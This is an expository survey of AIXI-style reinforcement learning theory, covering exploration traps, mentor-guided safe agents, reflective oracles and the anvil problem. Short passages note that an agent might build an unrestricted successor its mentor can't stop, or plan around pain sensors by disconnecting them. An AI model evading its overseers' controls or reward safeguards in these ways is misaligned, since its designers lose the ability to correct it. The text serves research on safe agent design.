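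If the agent could recover from a bad pull, Thompson sampling's eventual reward per step would average 0.525 under the prior. With the trap, Thompson sampling eventually receives 1 per step in world A and 0 in world B, and the average drops to 0.05. AIXI receives 0.5 either way. The other exploring agents also fall into the trap, because they can discover it only by pulling α.

If world A had a weight of 0.6, AIXI would pull α at the first step and end up in the trap too.

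### Why an asymptotically optimal agent tries everything

Thompson sampling still counts as asymptotically optimal after it falls into the trap. Leike pointed out that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, since there might be treasure inside. He concluded that when mistakes are irreversible, an agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal. He credits this formulation to Toby Ord.

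In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter developed this idea into two theorems. They use three definitions:

- A context is a set of finite histories, and the agent is in the context whenever its history so far belongs to the set. For a robot, one context might be "the latest image shows the edge of a cliff".
- An event is a set of infinite histories, such as all those in which the robot breaks at some point.
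- An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps returning to some context from which a fixed plan of k steps would cause the event with probability at least ε. The plan must be computable, a program must be able to recognise the context, and k and ε must stay the same. Otherwise, the event becomes inaccessible.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter call an agent incapacitated if its own destruction becomes inaccessible to it. They admit that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had a way to destroy itself. But a person or an autopilot that could no longer do anything dangerous would have lost most of its normal abilities. They give the example of psychiatric hospitals, which treat even pens as a means of self-harm.

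The theorems also need the No Heaven Assumption, which is that the agent's value in the true environment never comes arbitrarily close to 1, whatever the agent does. The agent can still receive rewards of 1, even infinitely many. For example, if the discount factor is 0.9 and the environment gives a reward of 1 at every second step and 0 at the others, the agent's value is at most 0.53, so the assumption holds. Without the assumption, an agent that received the maximum reward at every step could stop exploring and still be optimal.

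Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. If an agent is weakly asymptotically optimal, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning the agent no longer spends a positive share of its time in a context from which it could cause the event.

The proof first shows that a strongly optimal agent must try every action infinitely often in every context that keeps recurring:

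1. Suppose that a context recurs forever, but the agent takes a certain action there only n times.
2. Construct an environment that is identical to the true one until the agent takes this action there once more, and that then pays 1 forever. This environment is computable.
3. The agent never takes the action again, so it receives the same percepts in both environments. By the No Heaven Assumption, its value doesn't approach 1.
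4. In the constructed environment, the agent could have a value of 1 whenever the context recurs, because it is one action away from permanent maximum reward. The gap therefore doesn't vanish, and the agent isn't strongly asymptotically optimal after all.

The same argument, applied one step at a time, extends the result to plans of any length. If one of these plans destroys the agent with probability at least ε, the chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, the chance of survival is below 1 per cent after 5,000 attempts.

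One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, although it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to test it, and test it again if it survived.

The theorems don't require a formal definition of destruction. One could, for example, count as destruction every history after which a particular person would agree that the agent had been destroyed. But the theorems don't predict when destruction will happen, or whether the agent will become incapacitated instead. An agent could do nothing dangerous for a billion steps and still be asymptotically optimal.

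AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, so the theorems don't apply to it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter think it is reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges the risk is no longer worth taking.

### When the agent can recover

Exploration is much less harmful if the agent can repair its mistakes. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) formalized this as a condition called recoverability. It compares an agent that has followed the best policy from the start with one that follows the worst possible policy until step t and then switches to the best. An environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values from step t onwards approaches zero as t grows.

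World B with the trap isn't recoverable, because an agent that has pulled α has a value of 0 forever, compared with 0.5 for one that hasn't. The harmless version of world B is recoverable, because β is always available.

Leike and colleagues proved that a policy has sublinear regret in a recoverable environment if it is asymptotically optimal in mean and the discount function meets three conditions:

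- Every step has a positive weight. Otherwise the agent could lose any amount of reward at the steps it ignores.
- The weights never increase. If they went up and down, the agent could make its costly mistakes at the steps with low weights.
- The effective horizon grows more slowly than time. If it grew in proportion to time, the agent might repeatedly spend a fixed fraction of its life exploring.

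Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret in every recoverable computable environment. Only the true environment has to be recoverable, so the agent's hypotheses can include environments with traps.

Geometric discounting meets all three conditions, but it makes recoverability very hard to satisfy. Suppose that the best policy receives 1 at every step, and that an agent that has taken a wrong turn needs ten steps without reward to get back. With a discount factor of 0.9, those ten steps always cost 65 per cent of the value, however late they occur. Leike and colleagues therefore also consider the weights e^(−√t)/√t, for which the effective horizon slowly grows. The ten steps then matter less and less:

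| Discounting | Cost at step 100 | Cost at step 10,000 | Cost at step 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, factor 0.9 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| e^(−√t)/√t | 39% | 5% | 0.5% |

In environments that aren't recoverable, even an agent that knows its environment can have linear regret, because discounting makes it short-sighted. Suppose one initial action gives a reward of 1 for ten steps and then nothing, while another gives 0.5 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first has a value of 0.65 and the second a value of 0.5, so the agent chooses the first. After 1,000 steps, it has 490 less reward than the second would have given it.

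### Leaving exploration to a mentor

If the environment may contain traps, the agent needs a source of information about what is safe other than its own exploration. One option is a mentor, which can be a human or a trusted program, that sometimes chooses actions for the agent. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a regret bound for an agent with a mentor without assuming that the environment is free of traps, but only for finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

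For general environments, Cohen, Catt and Hutter proposed an agent called Mentee. It has a prior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. At each step, it calculates how much it expects to learn about both by letting the mentor act for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control, much as Inq decides when to explore. Otherwise, it acts as AIXI would.

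If the effective horizon is bounded and the priors include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, then with probability 1 Mentee's chance of handing control to the mentor approaches zero, and its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality. A mentor who knows which world is true would teach Mentee to pull α in world A, but one who always pulls β for safety would leave it with 0.5 in both worlds.

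Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested Mentee in a 10 × 10 maze where each tile had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor, BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling, and it left only about 7 per cent of its actions to the mentor.

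The mentor makes exploration safe, but Mentee can still fall into a trap when it acts on its own beliefs. If world A had a weight of 0.6 and world B were true, Mentee would pull α as soon as it acted for itself, as AIXI would.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, addressed this problem with an agent that plans for the worst case:

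1. Take the most probable environments, in order, until their combined weight exceeds a chosen level, such as 95 per cent.
2. Find the policy whose lowest value in any of these environments is as high as possible. Call this its pessimistic value.
3. Draw one environment and one model of the mentor at random from the current beliefs, and calculate the mentor's value in that environment.
4. If this exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is 0, let the mentor act. Otherwise, follow the policy from step 2.

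With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the two worlds, the agent considers both. The worst-case value is 0 for α and 0.5 for β, so the agent doesn't pull α on its own. It would do so only if world A had a weight above 0.95, whereas the threshold for AIXI is only 0.5.

Like Mentee, the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and almost never needs to ask for help. Cohen and Hutter also proved that the agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. This holds even if its designers can't describe the event, as long as a program could recognise it within the computing limits that define the agent's hypotheses.

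The proof uses an environment much like the punishing copies in the dogmatic prior. Let μ be the true environment and E the event, and let μ_E be a copy of μ that pays 0 forever once E has happened. Until then, μ and μ_E make the same predictions, so the evidence can't favour one over the other. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep μ_E among the environments it considers, any plan that causes E has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent then chooses a different plan or lets the mentor act. The probability that this protection ever fails is at most

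(1 − level of pessimism) / (prior weight of μ_E)

If μ_E has a prior weight of 2^(−20), keeping the probability of failure below 1 per cent requires a pessimism level of about 99.999999 per cent. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a long period in which the mentor chooses every action, which could greatly increase the weight of the true environment and its copy.

A pessimistic agent can do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between "heads", which gives a reward of 1, and "tails", which gives 1/2. The agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever its level of pessimism. But Cohen and Hutter could not put a limit on how long the agent takes to match its mentor, and the calculations are intractable unless the set of hypotheses is very simple.

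### Later work on asking for help

Two newer proposals give rates as well as limits. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies Markov decision processes with infinitely many states and possible traps. The agent asks the mentor for help whenever its situation is too different from those in which it has already received relevant advice. This relies on the assumption that an action that is safe in one state is probably also safe in similar states, which the paper calls local generalisation. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer.

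Both the number of questions and the regret relative to the mentor grow more slowly than time. The regret compares the agent and the mentor from the same starting state, so an agent that falls into an avoidable trap can't satisfy the guarantee by doing its best from there. But the bound on the number of questions grows quickly with the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constant factors, it allows about 32,000 questions in a million steps for one dimension and about 530,000 for ten.

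In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) return to AIXI's general setting and give the agent a prior under which rewards can be as low as −L, although the true rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and, under its prior, a lot to lose. If L is 100, it won't give up a steady 0.5 for an action it thinks has more than about a 0.5 per cent chance of leading to −100 forever.

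The mentor takes over whenever the highest value the agent expects falls to −1 or below. It also takes over at random, with decreasing frequency, so that the agent can learn from it. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the schedule used in the proof, these random periods take up about 19 per cent of steps around step one million and about 3 per cent around step one billion.

Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor at only about T^(2/3) of the first T steps, though the exact bound grows slightly faster. This comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so it wouldn't count the loss from an earlier trap. A separate theorem covers traps. If a program of K bits can recognise an event, and L is at least 2^(K+C) for some constant C, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. Unlike the 2020 guarantee, this one is certain, and the required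 value of L doesn't depend on how complex the true environment is.

The proof again relies on hypotheses that the history can't rule out. The universal prior includes programs that reproduce the history so far and give a reward of −L forever once a particular event occurs. The shorter the event's description, the more weight these programs have. If L is large enough, they ensure that any action that would cause the event for the first time has a value of −1 or less, so the agent doesn't choose it.

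Each additional bit in the description of the event doubles the required L, which can increase the number of times the agent needs help. With L = 2^20, a discount factor of 0.9 and a true environment of 100 bits, the theorem guarantees only that the expected number of safety interventions is below about 730 million. The agent also can't be computed exactly, and it avoids good novelties as well as bad ones. It may never achieve a result that requires abilities none of the mentors have.

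Ebtekar and Cohen also acknowledge that the agent might build a successor that lacks its restrictions. A mentor who took control of the original agent might then be unable to stop the successor.

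## Why can AIXI not model a world that contains AIXI?

AIXI and the exploring agents built on it act on their environment from outside. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why this matters with two imaginary characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold every possible game in his mind. Emmy lives in the real world and is part of what she is trying to change. Her mind is smaller than that world and is made of the same kind of parts.

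Demski and Garrabrant think AIXI is a good model of dualistic agents like Alexei. A dualistic agent is larger than its environment, and AIXI considers every computable environment in full detail, although no computer could run AIXI itself. A dualistic agent also acts through a fixed channel, so it is always clear which events are its actions. This can be unclear for Emmy, because a large enough world might contain copies of her that make the same decisions for the same reasons.

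A dualistic agent doesn't need to reason about itself either. Demski and Garrabrant give an example of what can go wrong for an agent that does. The agent can take $5 or $10, and it takes $10 unless it can prove that taking $5 would bring more money. It would therefore take $5 if it proved the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0". The first half of the statement would then be true because the agent gets $5. The second half would be true because, in logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. The agent can work this out in advance, so it can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, every statement with this property is provable. An agent that searches long enough therefore finds the proof and takes $5. AIXI avoids this problem because its hypotheses take its actions as inputs and don't predict them.

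The dualistic model gives rise to three separate complaints about AIXI:

- **Its hypotheses:** AIXI gives no weight to worlds that contain another AIXI.
- **Its location:** AIXI's computation doesn't take place anywhere in the world. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* describes a "Cartesian barrier" that only actions and sensory data can cross. Any real version would be a physical object, which its surroundings could damage.
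- **Its code:** AIXI's program can't change, whereas a real agent might rewrite its own.

Researchers have found a theoretical answer to the complaint about AIXI's hypotheses, but it doesn't resolve the other two.

### How uncomputable is AIXI?

AIXI's hypotheses are lower semicomputable environments, but AIXI itself is harder to compute. The levels that matter here are as follows.

| Level | What a program can do |
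|---|---|
| Computable | Give the answer, to any requested precision, and stop |
| Lower semicomputable | Give rising estimates that approach the answer, without a known error bound |
| Limit-computable | Give estimates that may rise and fall but eventually approach the answer, again without a known error bound |
| Higher levels | Approach the answer only with the help of an oracle |

Whether a given program ever halts is a limit-computable question. One can run the program, guess "no" while it runs, and change the guess to "yes" if it halts. The guess is eventually right, but while it is "no", one can't tell whether it will change. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that immediately answers whether any given program halts.

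Leike and Hutter argue in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that an ideal agent should be limit-computable, because ordinary computers can't approximate anything harder, so a harder ideal couldn't guide practical research. AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it, doesn't meet this requirement, for two reasons.

One reason is that two actions can be equally good. Suppose a program's current estimates of their values are 0.5003 and 0.5001. If the true values differ, better estimates will eventually show which is higher. If they are equal, the estimates may keep changing places forever. Either action would then be fine, but it is hard to find out that they are equal. Leike and Hutter avoid this problem by accepting any policy whose value is always within a small margin ε of the best.

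The other reason concerns environments that can end. With an infinite horizon, Hutter's 2005 definition counts rewards only in futures that continue forever. Suppose action α gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while action β gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The original AIXI chooses β. Leike and Hutter's revised version counts every reward received before the end, so it chooses α. The revised version is also easier to compute. Because rewards are never negative, looking further ahead can only add to the total, so a program can approximate it from below.

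The next table shows what is enough to compute each agent when its horizon is infinite. The "stronger oracle" decides whether programs that consult a halting oracle will halt.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that knows its computable environment | Limit-computable | Computable |
| AIXI, revised definition | Limit-computable with a halting oracle | Limit-computable |
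| AIXI, original definition | Limit-computable with a stronger oracle | Limit-computable with a halting oracle |

Leike and Hutter also proved that AIXI isn't computable, whichever universal machine defines its prior:

1. Suppose that a program could compute AIXI's policy. An environment μ could then run this program, pay 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and pay 1 forever after the first departure. This environment would be computable, so AIXI would give it some positive weight w.
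2. In μ, AIXI receives 0 at every step. By on-policy value convergence, its estimate of its own value approaches 0 and eventually falls below w.
3. Departing has a value of 1 in μ, and therefore at least w in the mixture. AIXI would prefer to depart, which contradicts the assumption that it never does.

### AIXI against a copy of itself

Suppose two AIXI agents repeatedly play matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails. The first player gets a reward of 1 if the coins match, and the second gets 1 if they differ.

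The first player's environment consists of the game and the second player. If this environment were in AIXI's class, it would be computable, because every lower semicomputable environment that never ends is computable. But a program for it would have to compute the moves of the second player, which is also AIXI, and no program can compute AIXI's moves. The true environment therefore has a prior weight of zero.

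The theorems about what AIXI learns do not apply in this game, because they require the true environment to have a positive weight. AIXI might still predict its opponent well if the opponent followed a simple pattern, such as always showing heads, but nothing guarantees this.

More computing power doesn't solve the problem. An agent with a halting oracle could predict ordinary programs, but not other agents that use the same kind of oracle. The problem also affects computable agents. If two programs try to predict each other by running each other's code, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither ever finishes. The game theorist Ken Binmore observed that a machine can predict the players in a game perfectly, but only if it isn't playing.

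### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists met the same difficulty before AIXI existed. They usually describe the outcome of a game as a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own policy. In a single round of matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability 1/2. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by changing only its own policy.

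Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 how players could learn to play this way. Suppose players repeat a game forever, and each one chooses the best policy given its beliefs about the others. If every player initially gives some positive weight to the policies the others actually follow, their play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer called this weight a grain of truth.

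Beliefs that meet this condition are hard to find. If all players consider the same class of policies, the best policy under these beliefs must also belong to the class, since the other players may be following it. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class with this property.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player more reward in that round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One class of policies cooperates until a certain step, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The class also includes a policy that never defects first. Against opponents from this class, a player only has to decide when to defect for the first time, so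 its best policy is also in the class. But if the class also includes "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action, the best policy may be outside the class.

Larger classes fail for other reasons. The class of all policies contains every best policy, but there are too many policies to give each one a positive weight. The class of all computable policies is small enough, but the best response to a mixture of them may not be computable. Before 2015, researchers knew solutions only for small examples like this one, and several proofs seemed to rule out larger ones.

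### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced an oracle, an imaginary device that predicts the outputs of programs, even programs that consult the oracle themselves. The programs can toss coins, so their outputs may be random. Each question to the oracle has the form "Does program T output 1 on input x with a probability greater than p?", where p is a number between 0 and 1.

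- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If it is less than p, the oracle answers no.
- If it is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random.

Some programs run forever without giving an output. The oracle's answers may then divide the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1 in any way.

A program that asks the oracle about itself and does the opposite might seem to create a contradiction. Suppose a program D asks whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

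If the oracle always answered yes, D would never output 1, so the answer should have been no. If it always answered no, D would always output 1, so the answer should have been yes. Most random answers don't work either. If the oracle answered yes with probability 0.6, D would output 1 with probability 0.4, and the oracle would have to answer no every time. But if it answers yes with probability 1/2, D outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. The oracle may answer at random only in this case, so there is no contradiction.

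The same mechanism allows two players to predict each other in matching pennies. Let p be the probability that the first player shows heads, and q the probability that the second player does.

1. The first player's expected reward is q for heads and 1 − q for tails.
2. The first player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (reward for heads − reward for tails + 1)/2, which equals q here. This is above 1/2 exactly when heads is the better choice.
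3. The first player asks the oracle whether this program outputs 1 with a probability greater than 1/2. It shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no.
4. The second player does the same. Its expected reward is 1 − p for heads and p for tails, so its program outputs 1 with probability 1 − p.

The players avoid an endless loop because each asks the oracle a single question about the other's program instead of running it. If q were above 1/2, the first player would always show heads, so the second would always show tails, making q equal to 0. A value of q below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction. The only consistent values are p = q = 1/2, which is the Nash equilibrium. Neither player tosses a coin of its own, because the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

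Fallenstein and colleagues proved that players who choose their actions in this way always play a Nash equilibrium. Their theorem covers games with any finite number of players in which each player acts once and knows the others' programs. They also proved that reflective oracles exist, but their proof didn't show how to construct one.

Leike and colleagues constructed a reflective oracle in 2016. Their algorithm lists all possible questions and builds a table of approximate answers. At stage k, it considers the first k questions, runs the programs in them for k steps and checks whether the answers are consistent with the results. If no consistent extension of the table exists, the algorithm changes earlier answers. Each answer eventually stops changing, so this reflective oracle is limit-computable. Programs can't in general use reflective oracles to decide whether other programs halt, because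 the oracles' freedom to answer at random removes the necessary information.

### Reflective AIXI

AIXI can use a reflective oracle if its class of environments changes too. The new class contains every environment computable by a program that can toss coins and query a particular reflective oracle. It includes all computable environments, as well as worlds in which other agents use the oracle.

In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) first applied the idea to prediction. They proved that a reflective version of Solomonoff induction converges to perfect predictions in every environment of the new class. One such environment always outputs the bit that the predictor considers less likely. The predictor comes to give each bit a probability of 1/2, and the environment outputs each with that probability. They then defined a reflective AIXI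 in the same way. If it learns that its world contains other reflective AIXIs, it roughly plays a Nash equilibrium with them.

Leike and colleagues then proved that the mixture over the new class is itself in the class, and that a program with access to the oracle can compute a Bayes-optimal policy for this mixture. The program chooses between two actions as in matching pennies, but compares their long-term values instead of their immediate rewards. Ties between values make AIXI hard to compute exactly, but they cause no problem here, because the oracle may give either answer and both lead to an optimal action.

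A world that contains other reflective AIXIs now has positive prior weight, so on-policy value convergence applies again. Each agent learns to predict the consequences of its own policy, even though its environment contains agents as powerful as itself.

### Do reflective agents learn to play well?

An agent whose prior contains a grain of truth may still fail to explore. Leike and colleagues show this with two reflective Bayesian agents that play matching pennies without knowing the rules, or even that they have an opponent. Dogmatic priors make the first agent repeat "heads, heads, tails" forever and the second always play heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Either could win every round by changing its policy while the other kept its own, but neither tries because of its prior.

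Agents that use Thompson sampling don't get stuck in this way. Leike and colleagues proved that in every computable game, even one the players don't know, the probability that a given player's policy is within ε of the best response approaches 1. This follows because Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean over the larger class of environments. The players may still respond badly to situations that never arise in play.

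In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) return to Kalai and Lehrer's original question about Bayesian players who know the game. They point out that the 2016 paper, which two of them co-wrote, neither stated nor proved a fully correct solution for this case.

In their solution, every player knows its own rewards and sees all the other players' actions. Its prior is over the other players' policies, not over environments. Wyeth and colleagues constructed a mixture of all policies that a program can compute with the oracle, and proved that the mixture belongs to the same class. A program with the oracle can also compute the best response to the mixture, so the class contains a grain of truth and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. In every infinitely repeated computable game, the players' behavior comes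 close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium with probability 1.

This result requires no extra exploration. Knowing the game can help. In matching pennies, for example, a player who knows the rules also knows that tossing a fair coin wins half the rounds on average, whatever the opponent does, so it won't keep following a policy that it expects to win only a third of the rounds. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that if the players care almost entirely about the next reward, both will end up choosing heads with a probability of about 1/2.

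Earlier proofs had seemed to rule out such a result. John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that, in many repeated games, no class of policies can meet four conditions at once. One condition requires every randomising policy in the class to have a deterministic counterpart, also in the class, that takes only actions the randomising policy takes with at least some fixed probability. The reflective class doesn't meet this condition because it contains a policy that, at each step t, does the opposite of what the t-th program in a list would do. Every deterministic program in the list therefore takes an action at some step that this policy would never take.

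Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different objection in 2001. Rational players randomise only if two actions have exactly the same value. If the rewards change by small random amounts, exact ties almost never occur, and the players fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theorem doesn't allow rewards to change by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also influences the players' beliefs somewhat through how it assigns the missing probability of programs that never halt, and this is enough to make the two actions exactly equal in value.

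### Which oracle should the players use?

A game may have several Nash equilibria, and for each one there is a reflective oracle that leads the players to it. Suppose that both players get a reward of 1 if their coins match and 0 if they don't. There are then three consistent solutions:

| Answers about this game | What the players do | Expected reward for each |
|---|---|---|
| Always "heads is better" | Both show heads | 1 |
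| Always "tails is better" | Both show tails | 1 |
| Random, with probability 1/2 | Each shows heads half the time | 0.5 |

The definition of a reflective oracle doesn't favour any of these solutions. The players coordinate only because they use the same oracle. If one player's oracle gave the answers in the first row and the other's gave those in the second, both players would predict a match and get 0.

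Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of a shared oracle is critical and hard to justify. They speculate that it might be reasonable for agents that cooperate to some extent, such as members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The choice of oracle also affects which environments the agents can consider. The class always includes every computable environment, and any other probability distribution is included for some oracles. Reflective AIXI therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of oracle as well as an arbitrary choice of prior.

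Reflective agents still need unlimited computation. An ordinary computer can approximate a limit-computable oracle, but there is no way to tell how long a given answer will take to become reliable. Fallenstein and colleagues note that the real world contains no reflective oracles. They expect that real systems that predict other predictors will need a way to represent uncertainty about mathematical facts, such as what another program will output.

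Reflective AIXI also remains a dualistic agent. Nothing that happens in its environment can damage its computation or change its code.

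## Would AIXI learn to protect its own hardware?

AIXI's definition doesn't mention the computer that a real version would run on. Some critics therefore expect a robot running a close approximation of AIXI to eventually wreck its own hardware, because it wouldn't know what the hardware was for. They call this the anvil problem.

### The argument

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the problem in a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias. He predicted, in words that Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem* preserves, that AIXI and AIXItl would "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". The argument has five steps:

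1. All of AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as inputs. None of them describes a world in which a physical object computes those actions.
2. AIXI therefore plans as if it will choose the best action at every future step, whatever happens to its computer.
3. So it sees no special cost in destroying the computer.
4. At some point, the chance that an anvil will bring more reward makes the experiment look worthwhile.
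5. In reality the computer does choose the actions, so the experiment destroys the agent.

The first two steps follow from AIXI's definition. The third could come about if the robot has learned the laws of physics. A fairly simple program that fits its history would simulate the world by these laws, but replace the signals in the wires to the robot's motors with AIXI's actions and copy AIXI's percepts from the sensor wires. In this simulation, AIXI would still control the motors and receive percepts after an anvil crushed the computer, as long as the anvil missed the wires.

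Now suppose that the robot receives a steady reward of 0.5. AIXI thinks it 98 per cent likely that dropping the anvil changes nothing, 1.5 per cent likely that it raises the reward to 1 forever, and 0.5 per cent likely that it lowers the reward to 0 forever. Dropping the anvil gives an expected reward of 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.015 × 1 = 0.505, which is more than 0.5, so AIXI drops it.

The fourth step doesn't always hold. If AIXI had given the disaster a probability of 2 per cent, and lowered the probability of "nothing changes" to match, the anvil would have been worth only 0.4975 and AIXI would have left it alone. AIXI can consider such a disaster without knowing that it has a computer, because a world in which the camera image goes black and the reward stays at 0 is computable. Nobody has proved that AIXI must destroy itself out of ignorance, although it may.

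Some theorems about agents like AIXI assume that the agent can always recover what it has lost. Yudkowsky also wrote that AIXI's mathematics makes this assumption, but it doesn't, because AIXI's hypotheses include traps.

AIXI would not learn that its decisions depend on its hardware by examining its own computer. The LessWrong Wiki describes a robot with a sensor pointed at its own memory chips. AIXI would learn to predict the sensor's readings, but it would still expect all its future actions to follow from what it remembers now, because none of its hypotheses connects the state of the chips with the quality of its decisions.

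A hypothesis in which physics alone produces the robot's movements, and AIXI's actions have no separate effect, can't influence what AIXI does, because it gives every action the same value. One defender of AIXI thought the evidence would eventually favour this simpler hypothesis. Even then, AIXI's decisions would depend only on the worlds where its choices make a difference, and in those worlds its choices come from outside the world.

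### Heat and radiation

An agent's hardware can also harm it in less dramatic ways. Soares (2015) described the Heating Up game in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* to show that Hutter's framework leaves out part of the problem. In the game, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one without effort, or crack the box open and take all ten, which requires an enormous calculation. A thermometer in the box measures the heat the agent gives off, and if the agent gets too hot, the box destroys the prizes.

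| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent takes one prize and stays cool | 1 |
| The agent cracks the box and stays cool | 10 |
| The agent overheats, whatever it does | 0 |

In Hutter's framework, the reward can depend only on the agent's actions, not on how it chose them. An agent that happened to know the code and one that spent hours calculating it would both take the action "crack the box", so an environment would have to treat them alike. Soares concluded that no environment in the framework can represent this game. Whether an agent could have cracked the box without overheating depends on its hardware, which the framework doesn't describe.

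Soares also announced the report on LessWrong, in a post titled *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (So8res, 2015). A reader replied that heat sensors on the computer could make the missing information part of the agent's observations.

The computer scientist Cole Wyeth also doubts that the game is a good test. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) considers two cases. If an approximation of AIXI can decide which calculations its hardware runs, these decisions are among its actions, and it will learn that some of them lead to heat and lost prizes. If it can't, the game punishes it for something it doesn't control, though with experience it could predict that it will overheat.

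Wyeth prefers a version in which the heat makes the hardware malfunction, so that the agent does things it never intended. A simpler example, which Wyeth credits to Samuel Alexander, is a robot that cleans up after a nuclear accident. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its future actions instead of predicting them, so it would keep returning to these rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

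This failure is clearer than the one in the Heating Up game, because the robot has seen the damage and received the low rewards but still draws the wrong conclusion.

### Human dualists and pain

Hutter has long maintained that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. A mistaken belief about where decisions come from need not lead to self-destruction, since many people in history believed that their minds were separate from their bodies and most of them lived normal lives.

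Critics answer that pain also protects people. A child who believes in an immortal soul still pulls its hand out of the fire. People born without a sense of pain do seriously injure themselves, even though they know as well as anyone that they have bodies. Some injure their eyes because other people's reactions amuse them, or jump off roofs to impress their friends. Others walk on a damaged foot until it becomes infected and they lose the leg. If humans avoid anvils because of pain, their example doesn't show that a dualistic agent would avoid them without pain.

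Anyone who builds a robot around AIXI has to decide where its rewards come from, and could imitate pain by connecting sensors that lower the reward whenever something strikes or overheats the casing. The engineers wouldn't have to explain to AIXI what its body is. AIXI would begin to avoid blows long before it had any theory about them. It would also favor the hypothesis "damage to this machine lowers the reward" over a list of every harmful thing except anvils, because the first hypothesis is shorter.

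This protection has gaps. Some dangers give no warning until it is too late, and an agent might learn to get around the signals, for example by disconnecting the sensors first. Wyeth expects that ordinary AIXI would probably destroy itself eventually, once it was powerful enough to plan around its pain signals. AIXI might also accept that the robot's body is useful but expect to do even better without it. Some people believe that brain damage impairs the mind but that death sets it free, and AIXI's hypotheses don't rule out the same idea.

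### What AIXI does after an action it did not choose

Wyeth and Hutter disagreed about the anvil for some time before they noticed that they were thinking of different agents. AIXI is the policy with the highest value in the mixture ξ from the first step onwards. This definition determines what AIXI does after every history it could produce itself, but not after a history that contains an action it would never have chosen, because such histories don't affect the policy's value.

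The gap matters only because real hardware is imperfect. Radiation or an engineer with a probe can replace the agent's chosen action with a different one, which is called action corruption. The agent's designers then have to decide what the history should contain.

The usual choice is to record the action that actually occurred and plan as well as possible from there. AIXI then behaves like someone who takes over a video game after watching another person play it badly. It uses the earlier moves to learn how the game responds to each button, but does not treat the poor play as evidence about the game.

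Wyeth describes an alternative that Hutter and he invented, which he now calls "hardened AIXI", after the practice of hardening electronics against radiation. This agent ignores the record of its actions and keeps only the percepts. At every step it does the following:

1. Calculate what AIXI would have done at the first step.
2. Combine this action with the first percept, and calculate what AIXI would have done at the second step.
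3. Continue in this way up to the present, which gives a history of real percepts and intended actions.
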